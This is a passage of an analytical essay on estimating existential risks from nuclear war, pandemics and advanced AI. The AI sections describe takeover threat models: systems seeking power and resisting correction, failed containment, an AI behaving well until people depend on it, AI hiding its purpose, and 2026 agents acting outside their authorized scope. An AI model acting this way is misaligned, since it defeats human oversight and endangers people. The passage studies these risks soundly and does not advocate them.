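Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class nuclear war as a "leverage" risk, in which damage multiplies in very few steps. A small group of people can set off a large arsenal through the chain of command, so there are few points at which anyone could stop the process. Epidemics grow through many smaller steps, which usually leaves more chances to respond. But a nuclear war continues only if people keep deciding to fire, and they may stop. In early 2024, Metaculus forecasters thought that if a nuclear detonation kills anyone before 2050, there is a 39% chance of more than 100 offensive detonations by then and an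 11% chance of more than 1,000.

The size of existing arsenals limits the damage a nuclear war could do. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the global stockpile fell from a peak of over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500, of which Russia and the United States hold roughly 90%. New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic arsenals, lapsed in February 2026, so estimates that assume its limits need revising.

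The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, considers the use of about half an arsenal more realistic than the 100% in some earlier studies, because a country would keep some weapons to deter others. It proposes four scenarios for future modelling: 2,000 warheads in a war between major powers, 400 in a more limited strategic exchange, 150 between regional powers, and a single detonation. The actual number in each case could be much higher or lower, depending on what the combatants decide.

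### Soot, cooling and famine

Cities set on fire by nuclear weapons would release soot. If the fires are strong enough to carry the soot into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out, it can stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the surface. Under this "nuclear winter" hypothesis from the 1980s, a war between two countries could cause famine in nearly every country.

Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) ran climate, crop and fishery models for six amounts of soot. The table gives four of these amounts. A teragram is a million tonnes.

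| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons and yield of each | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 teragrams | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 teragrams | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 teragrams | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 teragrams | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

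The first three rows represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last represents a war involving the United States, its allies, Russia and China. Calories from the main crops fall by 7% on average over the first five years in the mildest case, and by about 90% in the third and fourth years in the worst. In every row, famine kills many times more people than the bombs do. Since the world population in the model is 6.7 billion, even the 16-teragram war would pass the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

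These totals depend heavily on what survivors do. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food and that half the grain now fed to animals goes to people. Under those assumptions, 47 teragrams of soot would leave 2.5 billion people without food. But they also calculate that the same amount of soot would leave enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now used as feed, wasted nothing and shared the food equally around the world. Perfect sharing is hard to believe in after a nuclear war, but a complete end to trade is also an extreme assumption.

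The assumed size of the wars is also open to challenge. The worst case uses 4,400 weapons, more than twice as many as the largest scenario that the National Academies consider a plausible baseline. But halving the number of weapons would not necessarily halve the cooling, because once smoke is thick enough, adding more blocks little additional sunlight.

Researchers disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Two published estimates of soot per kiloton, one from Jon Reisner's group at Los Alamos and one from researchers close to Xia's, differ by a factor of almost 70. Much of the gap depends on whether separate fires would merge into a firestorm, a single blaze whose updraft carries smoke very high. A commenter on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* notes that Nagasaki had no firestorm, but also that perhaps 100 firestorms would be enough for a serious nuclear winter.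 On this view, averaging the Los Alamos result with the others makes little sense, because firestorms form in one set of models and not in the other. It would be better to estimate how many detonations would cause firestorms and then calculate the soot.

Forest fires provide a partial test of the models. Smoke from the large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 was warmed by sunlight, rose into the stratosphere and circled the world for months, as the models predict. But those fires sent up at most 0.02 teragrams of soot. Even the mildest case in the table needs 250 times as much (illustration), and that soot would come from burning cities, which contain very different fuel from forests.

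The National Academies did no modelling of their own and do not say which side is right. They judge the climate part of the chain to be relatively well understood. The fires, the emissions, and the responses of ecosystems and societies are among the least understood parts. Researchers know little about how much of a modern city would burn, how rubble burns, or how much of the rising soot would be washed out by rain. The National Academies add that the uncertainties compound from one step to the next. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided after the review appeared.

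The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* notes that many of them rely on the same underlying model data and calls for other groups to repeat the simulations. New work from the University of Exeter begins to do this. In *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues (2026) simulate a hypothetical war on the front line in the region. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine–Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* reports that even a small conflict causes years of severe disruption in the UK Earth System Model. Results from a second climate model strengthen the evidence that soot would cause cooling, but they cannot settle how much soot the fires would produce, which was the original point of dispute. The Exeter work also includes radioactive fallout, which the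 National Academies had no mandate to assess.

### From famine to extinction

In the worst case in the table, about a billion people are still alive at the end of the second year (illustration). For humanity to go extinct, they would all have to die too, or dwindle until none were left. Australia is the clearest obstacle to extinction. Xia and colleagues find that even with 150 teragrams of soot, its wheat would grow well enough in the cooler climate to give it far more food per person than most countries, though refugees would probably arrive in large numbers. New Zealand would also fare better than most.

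*No Place to Hide?* reviews which regions could best withstand different catastrophes and also finds Australia resilient in the widest range of scenarios, though no place is safe in all of them. Islands far from the fighting escape the bombs but depend on imported fuel, medicine and machinery, so their isolation may harm them later. This is a stronger reason to worry about collapse than to expect extinction, since people lived on these islands for centuries without imported fuel.

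Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked on nuclear winter, once guessed that 150 teragrams of soot would carry an extinction risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. His guess is one of the very few numerical estimates of this risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

### Why Ord and Grilo differ by a factor of a million

Toby Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over a century. The researcher Vasco Grilo calculated in 2024 that the risk of extinction from nuclear war is 5.93 in a trillion per year. Spread evenly over the century, Ord's figure is about 1 in 100,000 per year, or about 1.7 million times Grilo's estimate.

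Ord's number, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, is an overall judgement that he did not derive from a published chain of estimates. He presents such figures as right only to the order of magnitude. He considers nuclear winter the main danger, but thinks extinction is unlikely even then because places such as New Zealand would probably survive. Much of his concern is that civilization might collapse and not recover.

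Grilo multiplies three probabilities. The first is a 1.31% annual chance of at least one nuclear detonation, which he converts from the Metaculus forecast. The second is a 4.22% chance that, given at least one detonation, the world can no longer grow enough food. He gets this by simulating the number of detonations, the share aimed at cities and the soot per kiloton. He sets the threshold at 84 teragrams of soot, assuming that food relief and adaptation help as much as sharing food equally without waste. The third is a one in a million chance of extinction if the world can't grow enough food. The product is an annual extinction risk of 5.53 in 10 billion. He then takes the geometric mean of this and a much lower estimate, 6.36 in 100 trillion, which he gets by extrapolating from the death tolls of past wars to a war that kills everyone.

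The table works backwards from Ord's figure. It assumes, as an illustration, that he would accept Grilo's first two links.

| Step | Grilo | Needed for Ord's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon used in war, per year | 1.31% | 1.31% |
| World food production then falls below need | 4.22% | 4.22% |
| Extinction (Grilo) or existential catastrophe (Ord) follows | 1 in 1 million | 1.8% |
| Product, per year | 5.53 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
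| After averaging with past wars | 5.93 in 1 trillion | no such step |

The gap between Grilo's and Ord's estimates is a factor of about 18,000 from the last link, the chance that a world food shortage causes extinction, multiplied by a factor of 93 from the averaging (illustration). Different assumptions about near misses or soot could not close it. Even if a nuclear war were certain every year and always caused such a shortage, Grilo's one-in-a-million figure for the last link would put his estimate at a tenth of Ord's.

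Part of the difference in the last link is legitimate, because Ord and Grilo estimate different outcomes. Ord includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Grilo guesses that recovery would be extremely likely, and points out that no country could destroy more than about 3.4% of the world's urban land in a first strike. That figure is decent evidence against the physical destruction of civilization, but not against collapse through famine, lost trade and failed governments. No industrial civilization has ever collapsed worldwide, so nobody has tested either the 1.8% or Grilo's optimistic guess.

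Grilo's one in a million is hard to defend even for extinction alone. He derives it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, a million years, which implies a one in a million chance of extinction in an ordinary year. But his chain requires the chance of extinction during the worst famine in history, which would be higher. Humans are more adaptable than a typical mammal, which lowers the number, but there is no reason the two effects should cancel exactly. Oman's guess is 10 to 100 times as high as Grilo's. As an illustration, putting it in Grilo's chain gives an extinction risk of between 1 in 1.8 million and 1 in 180,000 a century. That may be too high, since Oman was considering more soot than Grilo's threshold.

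The averaging step also has two problems. First, it uses the geometric mean, which a low enough estimate from one model can make almost arbitrarily small. With equal credence in the two models, the probability of extinction is their ordinary average, 2.8 in 10 billion, which is 47 times the geometric mean (illustration). Second, the lower model is doubtful. In Grilo's fit to yearly war deaths from 1400 to 2000, the extinction risk drops below one in a billion only if he uses the 33 deadliest years or fewer. So few data points cannot determine the shape of the curve far beyond the deadliest year, and nearly all of those years came before any weapon could cool the planet.

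Critics of Grilo's estimate raise this point about model uncertainty. As an illustration, suppose someone is 99.9% sure that Grilo is right but gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to the annual risk being one in a million. That doubt adds one in a billion a year, which is about 170 times his estimate. Grilo replies that the weight a model deserves depends partly on its predictions, and that a model implying a high extinction risk fits badly with the history of war. This reply has some force against extinction estimates as high as Ord's, but it does not justify more than 99.9999999% confidence in an argument whose last step relies on an analogy with mammals.

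The comparison should list nuclear war twice, once for extinction risk and once for existential risk. The extinction risk is probably well below 1 in 10,000 a century, and the evidence does not support much more precision. The existential risk could be close to Ord's 1 in 1,000, but only if a collapse that begins with famine has something like a 2% chance of being permanent. Ord's estimate includes permanent collapse, the outcome that worries him most, so quoting it as the chance that nuclear war kills everyone overstates his view. Grilo's estimate excludes that outcome, so it does not measure the full existential risk.

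### Biological weapons and engineered pathogens

The same chain applies to biological weapons, but the uncertainty lies in different places. The record on the first step is mixed. Leading states ran large biological weapons programmes in the past, and ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it conceivable that some continue in secret despite the treaty banning them. Small groups have also tried to develop these weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to turn anthrax into a weapon, though its deadly attacks used nerve agent. Groups that would welcome a global catastrophe are rare, but advances in biology are reducing the money and skill an attempt requires.

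There are better precedents for a biological weapon causing a global catastrophe than for any other weapon doing so. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. These diseases were natural, and the people of the Americas had no immunity and no effective medicine. The two cases show that disease can pass the threshold for a global catastrophe, although some people survived even in the Americas, one of the worst cases on record.

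Experts disagree most about the last link. ÓhÉigeartaigh compares two assessments. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie call the chance of full extinction from a bioweapon or engineered agent "extremely low", while Ord gives 1 in 30 for the coming century. Ord's figure covers existential catastrophe of any kind, not only extinction, but that difference alone cannot explain so large a gap.

Those who think a pandemic is very unlikely to cause extinction point out that a pathogen spread by people would have to reach everyone to kill everyone, including submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a disaster shelter, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Those who think extinction is more likely reply that natural diseases are a poor guide to designed ones, because nothing in nature selects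 for killing an entire species, and that attackers could release more than one agent. A series of attacks might also cause extinction even if no single outbreak would. These arguments don't provide a frequency, and Ord's 1 in 30 is his degree of belief about technology that largely does not exist yet.

Biology therefore spans both existing weapons, which include known pathogens and the old state programmes, and future weapons, which would require new science. The row should be labelled to show which of them it covers. Mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses, are an extreme example of a future agent. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them.

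Whether existing weapons rank as a minor or major risk may depend entirely on whether the assessor counts pathogens that no one can make yet. For example, on Ord's figures, nuclear war alone contributes about 0.1% existential risk a century, while nuclear war and engineered pandemics together contribute about 3.4%. The cleanest solution is to list engineered pathogens in a separate row and enter any help from AI under the rule for shared causes.

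### Chemical and conventional arms

Chemical weapons have no clear direct route to extinction. They do not reproduce, so an attacker has to deliver a lethal dose to every victim. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention a deadly toxin spread through the whole atmosphere as a theoretical case, but no known arsenal comes close to that. In the chain, c is high because chemical attacks have happened repeatedly, but g is close to zero.

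Conventional arms have killed far more people than nuclear weapons, but they too lack a plausible way to reach everyone. They matter for existential risk mainly because a conventional war between nuclear powers, or between their allies, is one of the most likely ways for a nuclear war to start. The resulting deaths belong in the nuclear row. Even a regional war that stays conventional can weaken the cooperation needed to contain a pandemic or control a new technology. Like other existential risk factors, such a war belongs in the figures for those dangers rather than in a separate row.

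## Estimating risk from advanced AI

No AI takeover has ever happened, so every estimate of this risk is a degree of belief and is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Researchers have built these arguments by multiplying the probabilities of several premises, drawing fault trees, and testing whether particular scenarios could succeed.

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry that people will either turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Most of the work discussed here concerns loss of control, so misuse needs its own estimate. Part of that estimate will fall in the shared row for AI-designed pandemics.

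### Multiplying premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith argues that because power is useful for almost any goal, a capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to gain power over people and resist correction. He contrasts such a system with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but has no goal of spreading.

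Carlsmith's premises concern what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Each credence in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The running product is an illustration.

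| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Product so far | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | Progress may take longer |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Specialized systems that don't plan may do the work as well |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training and testing may remove most power-seeking |
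| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller failures may prompt action first |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | People may still contain the problem |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | A future run by AI might turn out well |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add one or two percentage points for power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises. When he put low and high values into the chain of premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood. Quoting the 5% without this uncertainty implies more precision than he claimed.

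In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note on the change gives only the new total. As an illustration, if premise 1 were certain, his earlier estimate would rise to 7.9%, and if premise 2 were also certain, it would reach 9.9%. Faster AI progress alone could therefore barely account for the revision. He had probably also become more worried about whether people can build safe systems or correct dangerous ones.

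### Do long chains push the answer down?

As with the chain for nuclear war, splitting the argument into more steps tends to lower the overall probability estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they don't raise the probabilities of the later ones as much as they should.

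The effect can be large. Suppose, for example, that alignment, the task of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. Premises 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 70%, 85% and 70% if it is hard, and 10%, 45% and 10% if it is easy. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's numbers, and multiplying them by the probabilities of the other premises gives 5.1%. But calculating the hard and easy cases separately and then averaging the results gives 10.4%. Someone who properly assumed premise 3 would have concluded that alignment is probably hard and put premise 4 at 80%, then, assuming premise 4 as well, put premise 5 at 66%.

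Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. To test his result, he compressed the argument into three premises with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also restated the argument in terms of what must go right and got the same answer. These checks are weak, as he concedes, because he already had the six premises in mind and was trying to be consistent. A better test would be to give the short version to people who haven't seen the long one.

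The chain's estimate can also be too low because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, a developer might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

Two of his other doubts could lower the figure. The story is very specific, and he suspects that very specific stories about the future are usually wrong. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are also unusually worried about it. He tried to account for both in his credences, but nobody can check whether he adjusted them enough.

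### A fault tree without numbers

A chain of premises has only one path through it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree to show several. Their top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that emerged from self-improving AI and became powerful enough to dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold for it to happen:

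- Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence.
- People build a "seed" AI, meaning one able to start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from causing harm.

The tree then branches into the ways these conditions could arise. A seed AI, for example, might be a new design or a digital copy of a human brain. Making the copy would require people to scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form and run the simulation. The AI might lack safe goals because nobody tries to provide them, the theory is wrong, a programmer makes a coding error, or an adversary interferes.

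The tree shows where a safeguard would act and which failures it would not prevent. For instance, people could correct the AI's goals along the way if self-improvement is slow, but if it is too fast for anyone to intervene, safety depends entirely on what the designers built in at the start. The tree also shows a trade-off in building a seed AI earlier. It might improve more slowly because the hardware would be worse, but its designers would have had less time to make it safe.

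Barrett and Baum's model does not give a probability. Each condition is either true or false, and they left numbers for later work because so many of the inputs are highly uncertain. They are also unsure how some branches combine. For example, they list four kinds of safety measure that designers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals and goals that stay stable as the AI changes. They mark that junction "AND/OR?" because any one of the four might be enough, or the AI might need all of them.

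Suppose, as an illustration, that each of the four measures has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, which has a probability of 0.16%. If all four are needed, safety fails when any one of them fails, which has a probability of 59%, about 370 times as high with the same inputs. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the junction a probability. With equal credence in both, again as an illustration, the chance of failure is about 30%, almost all of it from the version in which every measure is needed.

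Their description of containment contains a similar ambiguity. They first write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but then restate this as requiring both failures. If, for illustration, each failure had an independent 50% chance, the overall chance of failure would be 75% on the first reading and 25% on the second. Anyone who adds numbers to a published fault tree should first read each junction aloud as a sentence to check that it makes sense.

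The tree would also need changes before it could be used to cross-check Carlsmith's 5%. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that humanity's loss of control is not a catastrophe in itself, whereas Carlsmith is 95% confident that it would be. Their tree also requires self-improving AI, while his premises would cover systems that human engineers improved step by step.

### RAND's test of extinction scenarios

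In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a study he led at RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy. His team asked whether AI could succeed if it tried to kill everyone, counting only the death of every human as success. They did not estimate whether AI would try.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. It then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear war, disease and climate change. It found that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if AI gained control of every warhead. Disease was a plausible extinction threat, although isolated communities would be a major obstacle. Ordinary climate change would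 not cause extinction, but the team could not rule out a deliberate industrial effort to make the planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard but not impossible to bring about, and could not happen by accident. The AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, win human help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. But he considers it plausible that someone will build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

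The study gives no probability, and "very hard" does not imply one. Difficulty depends on who is trying. It would be very hard for today's AI systems to run a chemical industry without human workers, but that is little evidence of how hard it would be for a superintelligence with advanced robots. The study is most useful as a list of things to watch, especially whether AI can maintain its own power supply and hardware.

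The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team had used the wrong threshold, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to decide what happened to the population. The reply adds that a superintelligence would not be limited to the three methods RAND examined.

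The Rotterdam example supports a fair point about existential risk, but it omits the German army, which had already invaded. The Dutch surrendered to an enemy that could occupy their cities. An AI would first need soldiers, robots or human allies who could do the same, and the reply barely explains how it would get them, beyond manipulation and hired help. One reader complained that the reply offered no concrete strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory's answer, that humans cannot predict the plans of something far more intelligent, is reasonable, but it can't raise anyone's estimate of the risk much because it would apply equally to any scenario.

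RAND's result therefore applies to the step after Carlsmith's fifth premise, from disempowerment to extinction. Extinction risk from power-seeking AI is the chance of disempowerment multiplied by the chance that a disempowered humanity then dies out. If we assume, for illustration, that one in ten such outcomes ends in extinction, Carlsmith's 5.4% for disempowerment gives an extinction risk of 0.5%. If nine in ten do, the risk is 4.9%. RAND's work is a reason to doubt that extinction would be quick, but it is much less relevant to what an AI would do with centuries of uncontested control.

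### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

All these methods focus on a recognizable takeover or attack. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a sudden catastrophe of this kind "decisive" and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms build up for years. AI-generated propaganda weakens trust in elections and the press, automation disrupts labour markets, and cyberattacks make vital services less reliable. None of these alone threatens humanity's survival, but together they leave institutions so fragile that a modest shock sets off a chain of failures from which civilization never recovers.

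An estimate built around one event will miss most of this. Carlsmith comes closest to including it, because his fifth premise adds together the power-seeking of many systems. But that premise leaves out an AI system that floods a country with false news at its users' request, since the system is not seeking power. Barrett and Baum's tree requires a dominant superintelligence or a group of them, and RAND's team tested deliberate campaigns.

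One way to include the slow route is to estimate how often large shocks happen and how likely each is to cause permanent collapse, with and without the damage from AI. For illustration, suppose a severe global shock has a 20% chance of happening each decade. If 1 in 1,000 such shocks would cause permanent collapse in a healthy world and 1 in 100 in one weakened by AI, the risk per decade rises from 0.02% to 0.2%. AI is responsible for the increase of 0.18 percentage points, even if the shock is a war or a pandemic. Under the rule for risk factors, that increase belongs in the row for war or disease, with a note that AI caused it.

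The weakest step in the accumulative hypothesis is the one from a fragile society to one that cannot recover. Kasirzadeh does not specify how much damage would be critical, and societies have recovered from bank failures, propaganda and even world wars. AI could also strengthen institutions, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. Accumulative risk deserves an entry in the ranking, but the evidence for any particular estimate is even weaker than it is for an AI takeover.

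### The sceptics' case

Sceptics attack this whole line of argument at different premises, and an assessor should record which one each objection would lower.

Some doubt that AI has any route to takeover, because intelligence alone doesn't move anything in the physical world. Science requires laboratories, workers and experiments that take time, and people run the infrastructure AI depends on. People also react to danger. Carlsmith, who takes the objection seriously, notes that accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer nuclear power stations, and that most societies have refused to clone humans. A few alarming failures might lead governments to ban the systems responsible. This is his main reason for giving premise 5 a probability of only 40%.

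Those who consider an AI takeover plausible reply that AI could gain power in ways nobody would want to stop. A system that earns money, runs supply chains and advises governments gains influence because it is useful. It could pay people to do physical work, and copies of it could coordinate better than any human organization. If it expected to be caught, it might behave well for years and act only when people depended on it. Competition also makes correction harder, because a company that accepts the cost of safer methods may lose to one that doesn't. These arguments make takeover conceivable, but they assume AI systems that are extremely capable and trusted with a great deal. Their strength depends mainly on whether people would extend that trust after earlier failures.

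Others doubt that AI would seek power. Humans evolved to compete for status and resources, while AI systems get their objectives from training. Useful AI may consist of many narrow tools with no long-term goals. Barrett and Baum also cite writers who think that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative without help from its designers.

Bostrom's standard answer is that an AI could combine high intelligence with almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal would give it a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives the example of a chess program that hoards the world's resources to play better chess. Carlsmith adds that a program designed to lose at chess would not discover, as it became more intelligent, that it ought to win.

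That answer refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but it doesn't show that real systems will seek power. An AI that cares only about finishing a task by this afternoon has little to gain from taking over a country. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats misaligned goals and power-seeking, which Carlsmith's third premise combines, as separate claims. An assessor who finds the first likely and the second doubtful can then give them different probabilities. Whether systems will seek power depends most on how far into the future their goals extend.

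A third group of sceptics think progress will be too slow for these risks to matter soon. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argued that language models no longer showed the rapid gains of 2022 and 2023. Its main evidence was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that improved only modestly on earlier ones and made up answers about 37% of the time. But one disappointing model is weak evidence of a trend, and later systems have done far more. A more durable objection is that new ideas still have to pass through procurement, factories and everyday practice, which limits economic growth. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They consider papers by David Thorstad and Tom Reed perhaps the strongest available against an explosion in AI capability.

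Slow progress would lower premise 1 only because Carlsmith stopped at 2070. If the period ended in 2100, much of the delayed risk would still fall within it. Delay does help if people use the time to make AI safer or to build institutions that can control it, so sceptics who expect slow progress should also explain what would improve in the meantime. Doubts about factories and procurement apply mostly to how fast AI changes the economy, and less to software, which developers can copy and improve without building anything new.

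### How the evidence of 2026 should move an estimate

New evidence should change the probability of a premise only to the extent that the evidence is more or less likely if the premise is true than if it is false. The calculation uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 corresponds to odds of 2 to 3. As an illustration, suppose a set of incidents is one and a half times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. The odds then become even, and the probability rises to 50%. If the incidents are equally likely either way, the probability stays at 40%, however alarming they are.

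Incidents of 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their authorized scope bear mainly on premise 3, because they show how hard it is to build useful agents that keep to their limits. They are weaker evidence for premise 4, which requires enormous damage from systems in use. Before changing either figure, an assessor should find out a few things:

- Did the agent gain access, resources or protection from being switched off, or did it merely take a forbidden shortcut to finish its task?
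- Had the developer removed safeguards for a test, or did the incident happen in ordinary use?
- How many runs took place? Ten incidents in a thousand runs mean something very different from ten in a billion, and the number of incidents will rise with the number of agents even if each agent becomes safer.
- How did people respond? Carlsmith expected early failures of this kind, and one of his hopes was that they would prompt stronger precautions. An incident followed by real changes can lower premise 5 while it raises premise 3.

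Developers' findings about their own models can raise or lower the estimated risk. Premise 1 becomes more likely if a company finds that its model has dangerous skills, and premise 3 becomes more likely if it finds that the model can't reliably follow limits. A decision to delay a profitable release is modest evidence against premise 4, because it shows that developers don't always act on the incentive to deploy. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, but they have reasons to exaggerate a model's power or play down its faults, so a finding that outsiders have reproduced deserves more weight.

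Warnings from employees need separate treatment. In September 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had publicly acknowledged a "non-zero" chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade. The chance from asteroids is also non-zero, so this statement doesn't help rank the two risks. One of the researchers, Jacob Coxon, also wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." That ranks AI above other human activities, though he gave no number there. Employees' warnings deserve attention because they may have seen evidence that the public has not. But a warning adds little if it rests on incidents the assessor has already counted, and counting both would use the same evidence twice.

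Faster capability growth has the clearest effect. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a September 2025 meeting where participants still saw the leading systems largely as tools that depended on human direction. A year later, Rendall and colleagues described the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering as arguably an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. Faster growth makes premise 1 more likely. It also makes premise 2 more likely, since Carlsmith's main doubt about that premise was whether planning agents would be useful enough to build. It may make premise 5 more likely too, because people would have less time to learn from one failure before the next.

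The last table applies these judgements to Carlsmith's chain. The revised numbers are an illustration and not a forecast.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Revised | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 90% | Faster capability growth |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 95% | Developers already rely on agents |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | Agents outside their scope, developers' findings |
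| 4. Power-seeking causes vast damage | 65% | 65% | Incidents raise it, delayed releases lower it |
| 5. Humanity loses control for good | 40% | 40% | Less time to react, but stronger precautions |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | None |
| Product | 5.1% | 10.6% | |

The changes to premises 1 and 2 alone would raise the total to 8.4%, and the rest of the increase comes from premise 3. Premise 5 now matters most, because there is evidence for both raising and lowering it. If the incidents have made governments and companies much more careful, it might fall to 25%, which would make the total 6.6%. If growth is outpacing every safeguard, it might rise to 60%, and the total would be 15.8%. Two people who agree on what happened in 2026 can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of more than two. How governments and companies respond to incidents over the next few years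 should show whose estimate was closer.

These totals cannot go directly into a comparison that runs to 2100, because they stop at 2070 and cover only power-seeking AI. For illustration, we can take the 10.6% total and assume a 3% risk from 2071 to 2100 if humanity has avoided a catastrophe until then, and an independent 2% risk from misuse and slow collapse together. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each gives a total risk of about 15%. The 3% and 2% are invented and less supported by argument than any of Carlsmith's premises, so they should appear on separate lines where a reader can remove them.

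## Using the judgments of forecasters and experts

The methods so far produce different kinds of numbers. The fossil record gives an upper bound for natural risk, the estimate for nuclear war is a product of conditional probabilities, and Carlsmith's credences for AI stop at 2070. Elicitation, asking people for probabilities in a structured way, is the only method that gives a probability for every hazard with the same outcome and end date. It adds little new evidence, because forecasters draw on the same fossils, near misses and arguments as everyone else. It is useful because it puts their conclusions in a common form and shows how much informed people disagree.

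### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. In one of the organizers' summaries, Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In another, which covers other results for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI, more than Hadshar's total of 80.

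Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, described the tournament in *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Earlier estimates came from single authors, think tanks and a quick survey at a conference, and their definitions of an AI disaster ranged from annoyance to extinction. The organizers spent about six months on definitions, and their definition of an AI catastrophe was three pages long.

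The forecasters went through four stages:

1. Each person gave forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Everyone answered the questions about the main risks, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions.

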